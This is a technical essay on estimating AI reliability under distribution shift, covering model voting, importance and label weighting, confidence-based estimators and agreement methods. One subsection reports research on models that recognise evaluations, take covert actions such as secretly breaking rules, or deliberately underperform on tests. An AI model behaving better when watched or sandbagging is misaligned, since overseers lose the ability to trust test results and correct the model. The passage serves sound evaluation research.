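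In a classic 1986 experiment on shared failures, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had students at two universities separately write 27 versions of one program from the same specification, then ran each version on a million inputs. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Voting over several runs of a single language model can't help on tasks that the model never solves, which for GPT-5 include a third of the tasks of about two hours.

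### Three models reading chemical hazards

*More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) tested a vote among three different models. Each model read an image of a web page from the European Chemicals Agency and listed the hazard codes for a substance. The vote kept every code that a majority reported. Each model read the pages for nine substances ten times, which gave 267 usable results after three server errors.

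No model failed on the two substances with a single hazard code. The table gives the failures on the seven substances with several codes and a range for the overall failure probability, calculated with HIP-LLM assuming that such substances make up 80% of use.

| System | Failures, several codes | Overall failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 70 | 0.05% to 3.6% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 7 of 69 | 8.2% to 12.6% |
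| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 30 of 70 | 33.9% to 37.7% |
| Vote, calculated from the three models | – | 3.6% to 6.2% |
| Vote, observed | 1 of 70 | 1.2% to 5.0% |

The vote did much better than the two weaker models, Gemini and Qwen, but not clearly better than GPT-5-mini alone. If failures are independent, Gemini and Qwen fail together on about 4.3% of runs with several codes, and each time they can outvote GPT-5-mini, which never failed in the test. Designers should therefore compare a vote with the best single model available, as Tunctürk and colleagues recommend.

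The ranges are too narrow because they are calculated as if ten readings of one page were ten independent tests. All of Gemini's failures came from one substance and all of Qwen's from three others. When the researchers counted substances instead of runs, the range became 0.4% to 33.5% for GPT-5-mini and 4.8% to 40.7% for the calculated vote. Nine substances are too few to show whether voting helps, and the researchers did not choose them at random.

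Seven substances are also too few to measure how strongly the models' errors are correlated. Gemini and Qwen never both failed in the same run, though we would expect about three such runs if their failures were independent. But if Gemini fails on one of the seven substances and Qwen fails on three, the chance that they fail on none of the same substances is 4/7 even when their failures are unrelated.

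The study's sensitivity analysis adds little because it omits the more serious risk, that the two weaker models fail on the same runs. It varies the share of failures with a common cause, but includes only causes that make all three models fail at once. Such failures cannot be more frequent than the best model's failures, so raising the share from zero to its maximum moved the upper end of the range for the vote's failure rate only from 6.2% to 7.2%. If Qwen had failed on every run where Gemini did, the vote would have failed on about 10% of runs with several codes.

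The procedure that combines the answers can fail too. If it failed on 5% of demands, the range for the vote's failure rate would rise to between 8.3% and 10.8%, which is no clear improvement on Gemini alone. The actual vote failed only once, because of such a weakness. A server error removed Gemini's answer, and the rule then required the two remaining models to agree, which they didn't because Qwen had left out a code.

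Tunctürk and colleagues suggest sending disagreements to a human reviewer, but did not test this. With three independent systems that each fail 5% of the time, people would review 14% of demands, and all three systems would be wrong together on about one demand in 8,000. If half of the failures had a shared cause, all three would be wrong together on 2.5% of demands. Whenever they also gave the same wrong answer, the case would not be sent to a reviewer.

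## Estimating accuracy when the inputs change

Usage weights work when someone can sort demands into categories and count them. Often the assessor has only labelled test results from one setting (the source) and unlabelled inputs from another (the target). For example, a hospital may want to know how accurately an AI system will read its patients' scans, but the maker tested the system elsewhere and no doctor has yet confirmed these patients' diagnoses. What the assessor can learn about accuracy from the unlabelled inputs depends on how the two settings differ.

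### Three kinds of shift

Write x for an input, y for its right answer, and P_S and P_T for probabilities in the source and the target. Under covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes, but the right answers to a given input do not:

P_T(y|x) = P_S(y|x)

One branch of a help desk may get more questions about disputes than another, even though the same question has the same right answer at both.

Under label shift, the frequencies of the answers change, but the inputs that go with each answer stay the same:

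P_T(x|y) = P_S(x|y)

The standard example is an outbreak of disease. More patients are ill, but the illness causes the same symptoms as before.

Under concept shift, also called concept drift, the right answer to the same input changes:

P_T(y|x) ≠ P_S(y|x)

If a company shortens its refund period from 30 days to 14, a customer who asks for a refund after 20 days should get a different answer from before.

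These definitions overlap. A patient with a cough is more likely to have pneumonia during an outbreak, so label shift usually changes P(y|x) too. But under label shift P(x|y) stays fixed, and this restriction makes an estimate possible.

### Weighting by the inputs

Under covariate shift, a fixed system has the same failure probability q(x) on a given input in both settings. Its failure probability in the target is therefore

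p_T = Σ P_T(x) · q(x) = Σ P_S(x) · [P_T(x) / P_S(x)] · q(x)

The second sum is an average over the source, with each input multiplied by the ratio w(x) = P_T(x)/P_S(x). The assessor can estimate it from n labelled source tests, where f_i is 1 if test i failed and 0 if it passed:

p̂_T = (1/n) Σ w(x_i) · f_i

Statisticians call this importance weighting. Weighting by known task frequencies is the special case in which x is a category.

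Photographs and long messages almost never repeat, so nobody can find their ratios by counting. The usual solution is to train a second classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs, which requires no right answers. If it sees equal numbers of both and its probabilities are accurate, the probability d(x) that an input comes from the target is P_T(x)/(P_T(x) + P_S(x)), so

w(x) = d(x) / (1 − d(x))

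An input with an 80% chance of coming from the target gets a weight of 4. *Unsupervised Calibration under Covariate Shift* (2020) used such weights to adjust a model's confidence and found that enough noise in the weights made the result worse than no adjustment.

Like weighting by category, this method fails where the source has no examples. If P_S(x) is zero, the ratio is undefined, and the estimate leaves out those inputs. If the second classifier separates the two sets almost perfectly, the source probably contains little that resembles the target, but the classifier may be using an irrelevant difference, such as file format. The assessor can weight by a few relevant features instead, as long as inputs with the same features fail equally often in both settings.

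### How many tests the weights leave

Uneven weights also make an estimate less precise. Suppose every outcome has the same variance σ². The weighted average then has variance σ² · Σw_i² / (Σw_i)², while a plain average of n_eff outcomes has variance σ²/n_eff. Setting the two equal gives the effective sample size:

n_eff = (Σ w_i)² / Σ w_i²

If all the weights are equal, n_eff is n. But suppose 10 of 1,000 source tests are of a kind that makes up half the target. Each of these gets a weight of 50 and each of the others about 0.5, so n_eff is only 40. One more failure among the ten would raise the estimated failure probability by five percentage points.

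Analysts often cap large weights to limit this effect, but this introduces bias. A cap of 5 would reduce the ten tests' share of the estimate from 50% to 9% after the weights are rescaled.

The formula is only a rule of thumb, because it uses the weights but not the outcomes. Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018), in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, trace its derivation and argue that it is hard to regard even as a reasonable approximation. For the system that tells dogs from cats, with 900 dogs and 100 cats reweighted to four cats for every three dogs, n_eff is 288. The estimate is actually about as precise as one from 450 representative photographs, because the system rarely fails on the heavily weighted cats. If the failure rates were swapped, to 15% for cats and 5% for dogs, the estimate would be only about as precise as one from 220.

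A sample can also seem adequate because it lacks the rare inputs that would have had the largest weights. *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (2015) fits a curve to the largest weights and treats n_eff as unreliable if the curve's tail is too heavy. This check can reveal a problem, but no check on the weights can supply the missing test cases.

### Weighting by the labels

Under label shift, the assessor needs the ratio P_T(y)/P_S(y), but the target has no labels to count. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, recover it from the classifier's own outputs. Write ŷ for the output. A fixed classifier responds to each class in the same way in both settings, so

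P_T(ŷ) = Σ P_S(ŷ|y) · P_T(y)

where the sum runs over the classes. The unmarked target inputs give the left side, and the labelled source gives P_S(ŷ|y). With one equation for each possible output, the assessor can solve for the class frequencies P_T(y). For two classes, this is the Rogan–Gladen formula, which also corrects a judge's flag rate.

Lipton and colleagues describe a pneumonia detector trained in August, when 0.1% of patients had the disease. By January, it flags 5% of patients. Suppose that it catches half of all cases and wrongly flags 0.05% of healthy patients, which gives a flag rate of 0.1% in August. The true share of patients with pneumonia in January is then

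(0.05 − 0.0005) / (0.5 − 0.0005) = 9.9%

The failure probability has risen from 0.1% to 5%, almost entirely through missed cases, although neither the detector nor the disease has changed.

The method requires every class in the target to appear in the source, and a classifier that responds differently to each class, though not necessarily an accurate one. Lipton and colleagues prove an error bound that grows as the classes become harder to tell apart. With two classes, if the catch rate exceeds the false-flag rate by 50 percentage points, an error of one point in the flag rate shifts the estimated share of patients with pneumonia by two points. If the gap is only five points, the same error shifts the estimate by 20 points.

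*PAC Prediction Sets Under Label Shift* (2023) carries the uncertainty through each step of solving the equations for the label weights, instead of treating the weights as exact. Popordanoska, Radevski and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating calibration error under label shift without labels*, used label weights to estimate how far a classifier's confidence differs from its accuracy. Their estimates improved when they replaced the estimated class ratios with the true ones, so better ratio estimates would help, perhaps more than a different formula would. These methods are hard to apply to open-ended questions, which have no fixed list of answers to serve as classes.

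### One set of inputs, three accuracies

Suppose a detector predicts pneumonia whenever a patient coughs. In the source, half of the patients have pneumonia. Of those with the disease 90% cough, and of the rest 30% do. Out of 1,000 source patients:

| | Cough | No cough |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 450 | 50 |
| No pneumonia | 150 | 350 |

The detector is right about 800 of 1,000 patients (450 + 350), or 80%. In the target population, 84% of patients cough, compared with 60% in the original population, and no diagnoses have been confirmed.

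One possible reason is that the clinic now gives priority to patients who cough. This is covariate shift, because 75% of coughing patients still have pneumonia and 87.5% of the others still do not. The accuracy is

0.84 × 0.75 + 0.16 × 0.875 = 77%

Another possible reason is an outbreak of pneumonia. This is label shift, and the share with pneumonia is (0.84 − 0.3)/(0.9 − 0.3), or 90%. The detector is right about 90% of these patients and 70% of the rest, so its accuracy is

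0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 88%

A wave of colds would also explain the figures. If half of the patients still have pneumonia, the share of patients without pneumonia who cough must have risen from 30% to 78%. The accuracy is then 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.22, or 56%. This is concept shift, because a cough is now weaker evidence of pneumonia. Neither weighting method estimates the accuracy correctly in this case.

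More unmarked patients would not show which explanation is correct, because all three predict exactly 84%. Unmarked data can sometimes rule out an assumption, but data that fit an assumption do not confirm it. For example, label shift could not produce a clinic where 95% of patients cough, because even among patients with pneumonia only 90% cough.

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove a general version of this result in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. Suppose an assessor knows the full source distribution and how often every input occurs in the target. The assessor can then determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the target only if the assumptions about the shift leave a single possible P_T(y|x).

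The proof starts with two different versions of P_T(y|x) that both fit everything the assessor knows. It then uses a classifier with two possible answers, 0 and 1, that answers 0 wherever the first version makes 1 more likely than the second does, and 1 wherever the first version makes 1 less likely. This classifier is wrong more often under the first version than under the second. The assessor has the same data in both cases, so no method can give the right accuracy for both.

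The theorem is about methods that must work for every classifier, but the problem does not arise for some classifiers. If 80% of patients with pneumonia coughed and 20% of the rest did, covariate shift and label shift would both imply an accuracy of 80%, whatever share of target patients coughed. Garg and colleagues claim that, in an example with two bell-shaped distributions, the two assumptions give different error rates for every classifier. But the error rates are equal when the classes are balanced and the cut-off is midway between them, a case their proof misses because of a sign error. The theorem does not depend on that example.

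The choice of assumption has to be based on knowledge of how the data arose. An assessor who knows that the clinic changed its admission rules has a reason to prefer 77%, and one who knows of an outbreak has a reason to prefer 88%. Without such knowledge, the estimate should be a range that covers every plausible explanation.

### When inputs and labels shift together

Many real changes are neither pure covariate shift nor pure label shift. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2022), in *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift*, give the example of a company that loses more customers than before in some states and fewer in others. They propose a model called sparse joint shift, in which the labels and a few features can change together. Writing x_I for those few features and x_rest for all the others, the assumption is

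P_T(x_rest | x_I, y) = P_S(x_rest | x_I, y)

The SEES method looks for weights that depend only on the label and a few features, and chooses them so that the weighted source inputs match the target inputs as closely as possible. Users do not need to know beforehand which features have changed. The solution is unique only if the remaining features differ enough between the classes to reveal the labels, which is impossible if too many features shift.

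In one experiment, a model predicted who would test positive for COVID-19. In the source data, 40% of young people and 40% of older people were positive. In the target data, the researchers raised this to 50% for young people and 80% for older people, which changed the model's accuracy by 15.5 percentage points. SEES estimated a change of 16.7 points, compared with 26.3 for a label-shift method and 1.6 for a covariate-shift method.

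The researchers designed that shift to satisfy SEES's assumption, so the results on real differences between US states and between years are more informative. The table gives the typical error (root mean square) of the estimated change in accuracy, in percentage points, for two versions of SEES.

| Dataset | SEES, continuous | SEES, discrete | Label-shift method | Covariate-shift method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
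| Employment, by state | 2.9 | 3.0 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Income, by state | 1.9 | 2.4 | 3.0 | 3.4 |
| Insurance, by year | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 5.0 |

SEES did best overall, but its discrete version did slightly worse than the label-shift method on the insurance data. This contradicts the paper's claim that SEES consistently outperforms both. SEES also did slightly worse than the label-shift method when only the labels had changed, and its errors tended to grow when more features shifted. A related model in *A generalized approach to label shift* (2025) scored higher than SEES in seven of nine settings on data on the lung disease COPD, but lower in the other two. Assumptions that allow more kinds of change cover more real cases, but they require estimating more from the same data.

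### Changed customers or faulty data

Inputs can also appear to change when nothing in the world has changed. Suppose a music service predicts which subscribers will leave, partly from how much they listen. If recorded listening time drops, subscribers may have lost interest, or a fault may have replaced the records with zeros. The inputs look much the same either way, but only a real loss of interest makes subscribers more likely to leave.

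Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, simulated both changes on data from such a service. They compared importance weighting with optimal transport, which matches each target input to a labelled source input. Optimal transport assumes that the change has altered the recorded features but not the right answers. The table shows the average error in the estimated F1 score, which ranges from 0 to 1 and combines the share of leavers the model finds with the share of its warnings that are correct.

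| Cause of the shift | Assume no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subscribers listen less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Half of the records lose their listening data | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method works when its assumption holds but does worse than no correction when the assumption is false. If both changes happen at once, making no correction works better than either method.

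Their own method deals with the two causes separately:

1. Find the faults from the records that data systems keep, such as a log of failed attempts to combine two tables.
2. Reproduce those faults in the labelled source data, for example by deleting the same share of listening records.
3. Weight the source subscribers to match the target, using only the features that the faults did not affect.
4. Run the model on the altered source data and compare its predictions with the known labels.

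When the subscription data had missing values, the average error in estimated accuracy was 3.0 percentage points with the combined method, 4.9 with importance weighting and 13.5 when assuming no change. When the activity data were out of date, the combined method had an average error of 0.08 in the estimated F1 score. Importance weighting did worse than assuming no change, with an error of 0.17 compared with 0.11. The combined method also did best on average across twelve other tabular datasets, but not in every test. On loan defaults with missing values, assuming no change gave the smallest error in the estimated F1 score.

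The method can also estimate how much repairing a data fault would improve accuracy. In a simulated twelve-week deployment, a failed link to customers' profiles affected many records in week 6, but repairing it would have improved predictions very little. A change in how the system coded payment methods had a larger effect on accuracy. The number of records a fault affects is therefore a poor guide to how much it reduces accuracy.

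These results come from favourable conditions, because the researchers introduced the faults themselves and, in the main experiments, gave the method exact information about which faults were present. The estimates got worse when they withheld some of this information. In week 8 of the simulated deployment, the model's performance fell sharply as the share of subscribers who left nearly doubled. The combined method missed this fall, which came from the original data, not the simulated faults.

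### When the system recognises a test

Every method so far assumes that the system treats a given input the same way during a test and in use. An AI model that recognises tests may behave differently, so its failure probability on the same task could be q_test(x) during a test and q_use(x) in use. Weighting the inputs would then only give a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity. If "looks like a test" counts as part of the input, the problem is missing examples, since the source contains nothing that looks like real use.

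OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, reported evidence of this effect in September 2025 in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They trained models to reason about written rules against deception before acting, then measured how often the models took covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test. Across 26 kinds of evaluation, the rate for OpenAI's o3 fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the models often wrote in their reasoning that they might be in an evaluation, and experiments that varied this awareness showed that it reduced covert actions. The researchers therefore could not rule out that some of the improvement came from the models recognising the tests.

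In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues measured how well models can recognise a test when asked. They gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from evaluations and some from real use. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the evaluation as more likely to be a test 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. This shows that models can recognise tests, but not that they do so unprompted or behave differently when they do.

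A model's ability to recognize tests has already limited what outside testers can conclude. According to Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Apollo Research gave no formal assessment of the model's alignment. The model so often said it was being evaluated that Apollo did not expect to learn much without substantial further experiments.

This evidence mostly concerns misconduct, where a model may have a reason to behave better when observed. It is much weaker for ordinary mistakes, because a model that cannot solve an equation will fail whether or not it recognises the test. A model that deliberately underperforms in tests can create the opposite bias, making it look less capable than it is.

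Suppose an assessor runs 1,000 tests for rule-breaking. The model mentions a possible test in 900 of them and breaks a rule in two. In the other 100, it breaks a rule in three. The overall failure rate is 0.5%. If the model suspects a test in only 5% of real use, weighting the two groups accordingly gives

0.05 × 0.2% + 0.95 × 3% = 2.9%

The effective sample size is about 111, and the 95% Clopper–Pearson interval for the 100 runs in which the model did not say it suspected a test is 0.6% to 8.5%. This correction assumes that the model mentions every suspicion and that the tests it failed to recognise are otherwise like the rest. If the model recognised some tests without saying so, the estimate would be too low.

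Running more tests of the same kind does not reduce this bias. If a model might avoid a failure when it is being observed, a low failure rate in tests it can recognise is evidence only about its behaviour in such tests. Evidence about actual use has to come from tests that the model cannot distinguish from actual use, or from real cases sampled and checked afterwards.

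## Estimating accuracy from confidence, agreement and a few new labels

Another family of methods estimates accuracy from the model's outputs, whereas the weighting methods compare the inputs of two settings. A classifier assigns a probability to each possible answer, and its confidence is the probability of the answer it chooses. If a new hospital's scans make a diagnostic model less confident, its accuracy there has probably fallen. These methods try to estimate the size of the drop without any confirmed diagnoses.

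### Average confidence

The simplest estimate of accuracy is the model's average confidence on the target inputs. This estimate is correct if the model is calibrated on those inputs, meaning that answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. But neural networks are often overconfident, which makes the estimate too high. In tests by Garg and colleagues, average confidence differed from the true accuracy by 18 percentage points on natural variants of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, and by 34 points on satellite images.

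Temperature scaling reduces overconfidence by dividing the model's raw scores by a constant, chosen to make confidence match accuracy on labelled source data. It cut these two errors to 6 and 13 points. Some error remains because a constant that fits the source may not fit the target. Another correction starts with source accuracy and subtracts the drop in average confidence from source to target. This cancels any overconfidence that is the same in both settings, but a model may be more overconfident on unfamiliar inputs.

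### Average thresholded confidence

Garg and colleagues proposed average thresholded confidence (ATC) in 2022. It uses confidence only to sort cases, so the numbers themselves need not be accurate:

1. Run the model on labelled source cases that it did not see in training, and record its failure rate.
2. Find the threshold t for which the share of source cases with confidence below t equals that failure rate.
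3. Run the model on the unlabelled target cases. The share with confidence below t is the estimated failure probability.

Suppose there are ten cases from each setting, ordered by confidence:

| Case | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Target | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.52 |

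The model is wrong on source cases 4 and 10, so its failure rate is 20%. A threshold of 0.80 matches that rate, because two of the ten source cases have confidence below it. Four of the ten target cases fall below 0.80, so the estimated accuracy on the target is 60%. Using the target's average confidence as the estimate gives 81%. Average confidence drops from 88% on the source to 81% on the target, and subtracting that drop from the source accuracy of 80% gives 73%. The target data alone are not enough to tell which of the three estimates is closest.

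The threshold does not separate right answers from wrong ones. Source case 4 is wrong but lies above it, and case 9 is right but lies below it. These two mistakes cancel out, and ATC is exact whenever they do so in the target:

P_T(wrong and above t) = P_T(right and below t)

ATC overestimates accuracy on the target data when the model makes more confident errors there than on the source data, and more hesitant correct answers don't offset them. Garg and colleagues prove that ATC works in a simple model with one reliable feature and one misleading feature, as long as only the misleading feature's link to the answer changes.

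The table shows the average absolute error, in percentage points, of three estimates after temperature scaling. The experiments used small image and text classifiers, so the figures are now mainly of historical interest.

| Target data | Average confidence | Drop in confidence | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, natural variants | 6.0 | 5.8 | 0.8 |
| Satellite images | 12.8 | 4.5 | 2.7 |
| Microscope images of cells | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.5 |
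| Product reviews | 2.4 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| Online comments | 11.0 | 11.0 | 7.1 |
| Living things, unfamiliar kinds | 26.1 | 25.7 | 11.4 |
| Objects, unfamiliar kinds | 29.9 | 29.3 | 18.3 |

ATC has the smallest error in every row, but its advantage varies widely. The paper claims that ATC is at least two to four times more accurate than earlier methods, but this is not true for the cell images or product reviews. It also reports errors of 0.4 to 5.8 points outside the last two kinds of data, although its results include an error of 7.1 points for online comments. In the last two rows, the target has the same categories as the source but includes subtypes that the source lacked, such as different breeds of dog. The errors there are too large for most decisions, and a new group of users could cause similar errors.

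### Accuracy on the line

Results for many models can reveal a pattern that a single model cannot. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models and tested each on data from its source and on shifted data. When they plotted one accuracy against the other, the points often fell almost exactly on a straight line:

Φ⁻¹(accuracy on target) = a · Φ⁻¹(accuracy on source) + b

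Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into standard deviations of a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Without this conversion, the line would bend near 0% and 100%. For models trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and tested on CIFAR-10.2, a later recreation of that set, the line explained 99.7% of the variation in target accuracy. Neural networks and much older kinds of classifier lay on the same line, and longer training or more data moved a model along it.

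Finding the line this way requires labels from the target, which the assessor does not have. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found a way around this. For two neural networks, they measured how often both gave the same answer on the source and how often on the target, which needs no labels. Where accuracy followed a line, agreement between pairs of networks did too, and the two lines had nearly the same slope and height. Their basic method is as follows:

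1. Collect several models for the same task and run them on the source and the target.
2. For each pair, calculate the share of source cases and of target cases on which the two models agree.
3. Convert the shares with Φ⁻¹ and fit a line through the pairs.
4. Put each model's source accuracy into the equation of that line.

For a model with 95% accuracy on the source, the agreement line predicts 89% accuracy on CIFAR-10.1, another recreation of the dataset, and the true accuracy line predicts 88%. The lines differ more for CIFAR-10.2, where they predict 88% and 84%. A refined version of the method also uses each model's own agreement with the others on the target, and needs at least three models. The table compares the refined version's average error with ATC's, in percentage points. R² is the share of variation that a line explains.

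| Target data | R² for accuracy | R² for agreement | Error, agreement method | Error, ATC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 0.999 | 0.997 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 0.999 | 0.996 | 3.9 | 4.4 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.997 | 0.993 | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| Satellite images | 0.998 | 0.995 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| Wildlife cameras | 0.738 | 0.424 | 5.0 | 12.1 |
| Cancer tissue, new hospital | 0.263 | 0.226 | 5.5 | 11.9 |

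On the last two datasets, the pairs of models do not lie close to a line, so the assessor can see without labels that the agreement method's estimate is doubtful. ATC has no such check. However, a close fit to the line does not guarantee a good estimate, as CIFAR-10.2 shows. The paper reports that errors stay within 2 points where the line holds, but its figures for CIFAR-10.2 and ImageNet-V2 exceed that.

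### When the line weakens or reverses

On the tissue data, source accuracy can be a poor guide to target accuracy. The models look for tumours in microscope images from a hospital that was not in the training data and that may stain its slides differently. Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% source accuracy had target accuracies ranging from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%.

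Sometimes models with higher source accuracy have lower target accuracy. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022) found this inverse correlation on the tissue data and on four of five other datasets, among models that differed in their random starting points and length of training. In such cases, choosing the model with the best source accuracy would tend to select a worse one for the target.

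Wrong labels in the training data are one possible reason why models that are more accurate on the source data can be less accurate on the target data. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) used handwritten digits whose colour usually matched the digit in the source data, but less often in the target data. With correct training labels, models that did better on the source also did better on the target. When some labels were wrong and the models trained until they had memorised them, models that did better on the source did worse on the target. Stopping training earlier restored the original relation.

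The agreement method can also fail when the accuracy line holds, if the models are too similar. Most developers now fine-tune a large pretrained model, which means training it briefly for their task. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) compared ways of producing several versions of one such model. Versions that differed only in the order or selection of their training examples kept agreeing on shifted data even where they were wrong. Their agreement still followed a strong line, but with the wrong slope, so the built-in warning did not appear.

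The versions' errors differed enough to estimate accuracy from agreement when each version started with a different random final layer, the part that turns the model's internal features into an answer. For reading-comprehension questions about Reddit posts, the average relative error of the estimates was 3.5% with random final layers, 9.6% with reordered examples and 13.9% with different selections of examples. The base models were mostly small and old, such as GPT-2, but the lesson for today's models is that versions of one model do not make independent errors.

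### Scores that rank models

Some methods produce a score that tends to rise or fall with accuracy but don't estimate accuracy itself. In *Leveraging Gradients for Unsupervised Accuracy Estimation under Distribution Shift*, Xie, Odonnat and colleagues (2024) use the size of a gradient as the score. They treat the model's confident answers on the target data as correct and give the other cases random labels. The gradient shows how the weights of the final layer would have to change to fit these labels better, and a large gradient suggests low accuracy. Xie and colleagues report that their score correlates better with accuracy than eight earlier methods on eleven benchmarks. Turning the score into a percentage would still require labelled results from comparable shifts, and calculating it requires access to the model's weights, which many suppliers do not give.

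Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) ran the broadest comparison, *ODP-Bench*, which covered ten methods, 29 shifted datasets and 1,444 trained models. They measured how well each method ranked the models on each dataset, and counted a rank correlation above 0.7 as effective. By that standard, agreement was effective on 20 of the 29 datasets and ATC on 19. Most methods did well on artificial damage such as blur or noise, which earlier papers had tested most often, but many failed on natural changes.

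The methods did worst on groups for which the models had learned a misleading shortcut. In one dataset of celebrity photographs, most blond people are women, so models confidently misjudge the hair colour of blond men. None of the ten methods was effective for that group. On chest X-rays of ill women, six of the ten tended to rank better models below worse ones. Even a perfect ranking would not show whether the best model is right 95% or 60% of the time.

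### Do the methods work for language models?

Nearly all this evidence comes from classifiers that choose from a fixed list of answers. *ODP-Bench* has only two text datasets, product reviews and online comments, and neither requires the model to write an answer. ATC and agreement ranked models fairly well on both, with correlations between 0.75 and 0.82.

For models that write their answers, the confidence score must stay reliable when the questions change. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) compared the probabilities that models assign to their own words with a score trained on whether a model's repeated answers agree. On mathematics problems in a new language, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 14 points for the word probabilities and 8 for the trained score. Average confidence cannot differ from accuracy by more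 than this gap, so the trained score is an improvement, although 8 points is still a wide margin. A variant that adjusted the word probabilities did well on familiar questions but worse than the unadjusted probabilities on new kinds of mathematics problem, so a threshold fitted on one set of questions may not work on another. *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* (2025) proposes checking this by setting a threshold on one dataset and measuring how much the share of cases it catches changes on another.

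Agreement between language models is weaker evidence of accuracy because they often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. In the 15-model test reported in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

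Because of these shared errors, agreement can fall much less than accuracy. Suppose two models are each right on 80% of multiple-choice questions, and both are wrong on 10%. When both are wrong, they choose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. They are then both right on 70% of questions and give the same wrong answer on 6%, so they agree on 76%. On harder questions, each is right only 60% of the time, and both are wrong on 30%. If they still choose the same wrong answer in 60% of those cases, they agree on 50% + 18%, or 68%, of questions. Their accuracy has fallen by 20 points but their agreement by only 8. The agreement method can still work if its line reflects this difference, but checking that requires labels. If a company shortens its refund period and every model still gives the old rule, agreement and confidence may not fall at all.

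*Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026) shows the same problem. Three language models classified students' difficulties in 100 items from mathematics tutoring dialogues. Their agreement with one another, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect), was 0.76 to 0.78, which researchers usually call substantial. Their agreement with the labels that two human raters settled on after discussion was only 0.52 to 0.60. The task was difficult for people too, since the raters' agreement before discussion was only about 0.59. Even so, the comparison shows that high agreement between models does not measure how often they are right.

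Agreement can still help choose between models. *Evaluating LLMs Without Oracle Feedback* (2025) compares a language model's labels with those of a smaller "student" model and reports that a ratio based on their agreement correlates strongly with the accuracy of the labels. Newer estimators combine several signals. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) merges two models' predictions before applying an ATC-style threshold. *Learning to Evaluate* (2026) describes an estimator that learns from how earlier models' outputs changed between datasets and aims to give an interval with each estimate. These intervals can be trusted only if the new shift resembles the ones the estimator learned from.

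Some evidence supports using confidence and agreement to compare language models or to notice a fall in their accuracy. The evidence does not support treating either as a measurement of accuracy in a new setting.

### What a hundred labels add

A random sample of target cases, correctly labelled, gives an unbiased estimate of accuracy under any kind of shift. If the true accuracy is 90%, the standard error with 100 labels is √(0.9 × 0.1/100), or 3 points, so the 95% margin is about 6 points either way. With 400 labels, the margin is about 3 points.

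The errors in the ATC table are average errors, which are smaller than 95% margins like that one. The average error of an estimate from 100 random labels is about 2.4 points at 90% accuracy, and at most about 4 points at any accuracy. ATC's average error was smaller on the variants of ImageNet and on product reviews, but much larger on unfamiliar kinds of object. A hundred new labels are therefore often more useful than a sophisticated method that uses none, and their margin of error is known beforehand.

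An assessor can use the same labels to test a label-free estimate. If ATC's estimate of 90% accuracy is correct, the chance of 16 or more failures in 100 labelled cases is 4%. If the assessor rejects the estimate at 16 or more failures, the test will catch the error about 87% of the time when the true accuracy is 80%, but only about 43% of the time when it is 85%, so detecting smaller errors reliably requires a larger sample.

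Prediction-powered inference can also make a small set of human labels go further, and *PRECISE* (2026) applies it to systems that rank search results.

### Choosing which cases to label

Confidence also helps the assessor decide which cases to label. Suppose the model is confident on 80% of target cases and fails on 2.5% of them, but fails on 40% of the other cases. The overall failure rate is 2% + 8%, or 10%. The assessor can use stratified sampling, treating the two groups like categories of demand, testing each separately and weighting the results by each group's share of cases.

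| How the assessor chooses 100 cases | Confident cases | Other cases | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | about 80 | about 20 | ±5.9 points |
| Stratified, in proportion | 80 | 20 | ±5.1 points |
| Stratified, for the smallest error | 56 | 44 | ±4.4 points |

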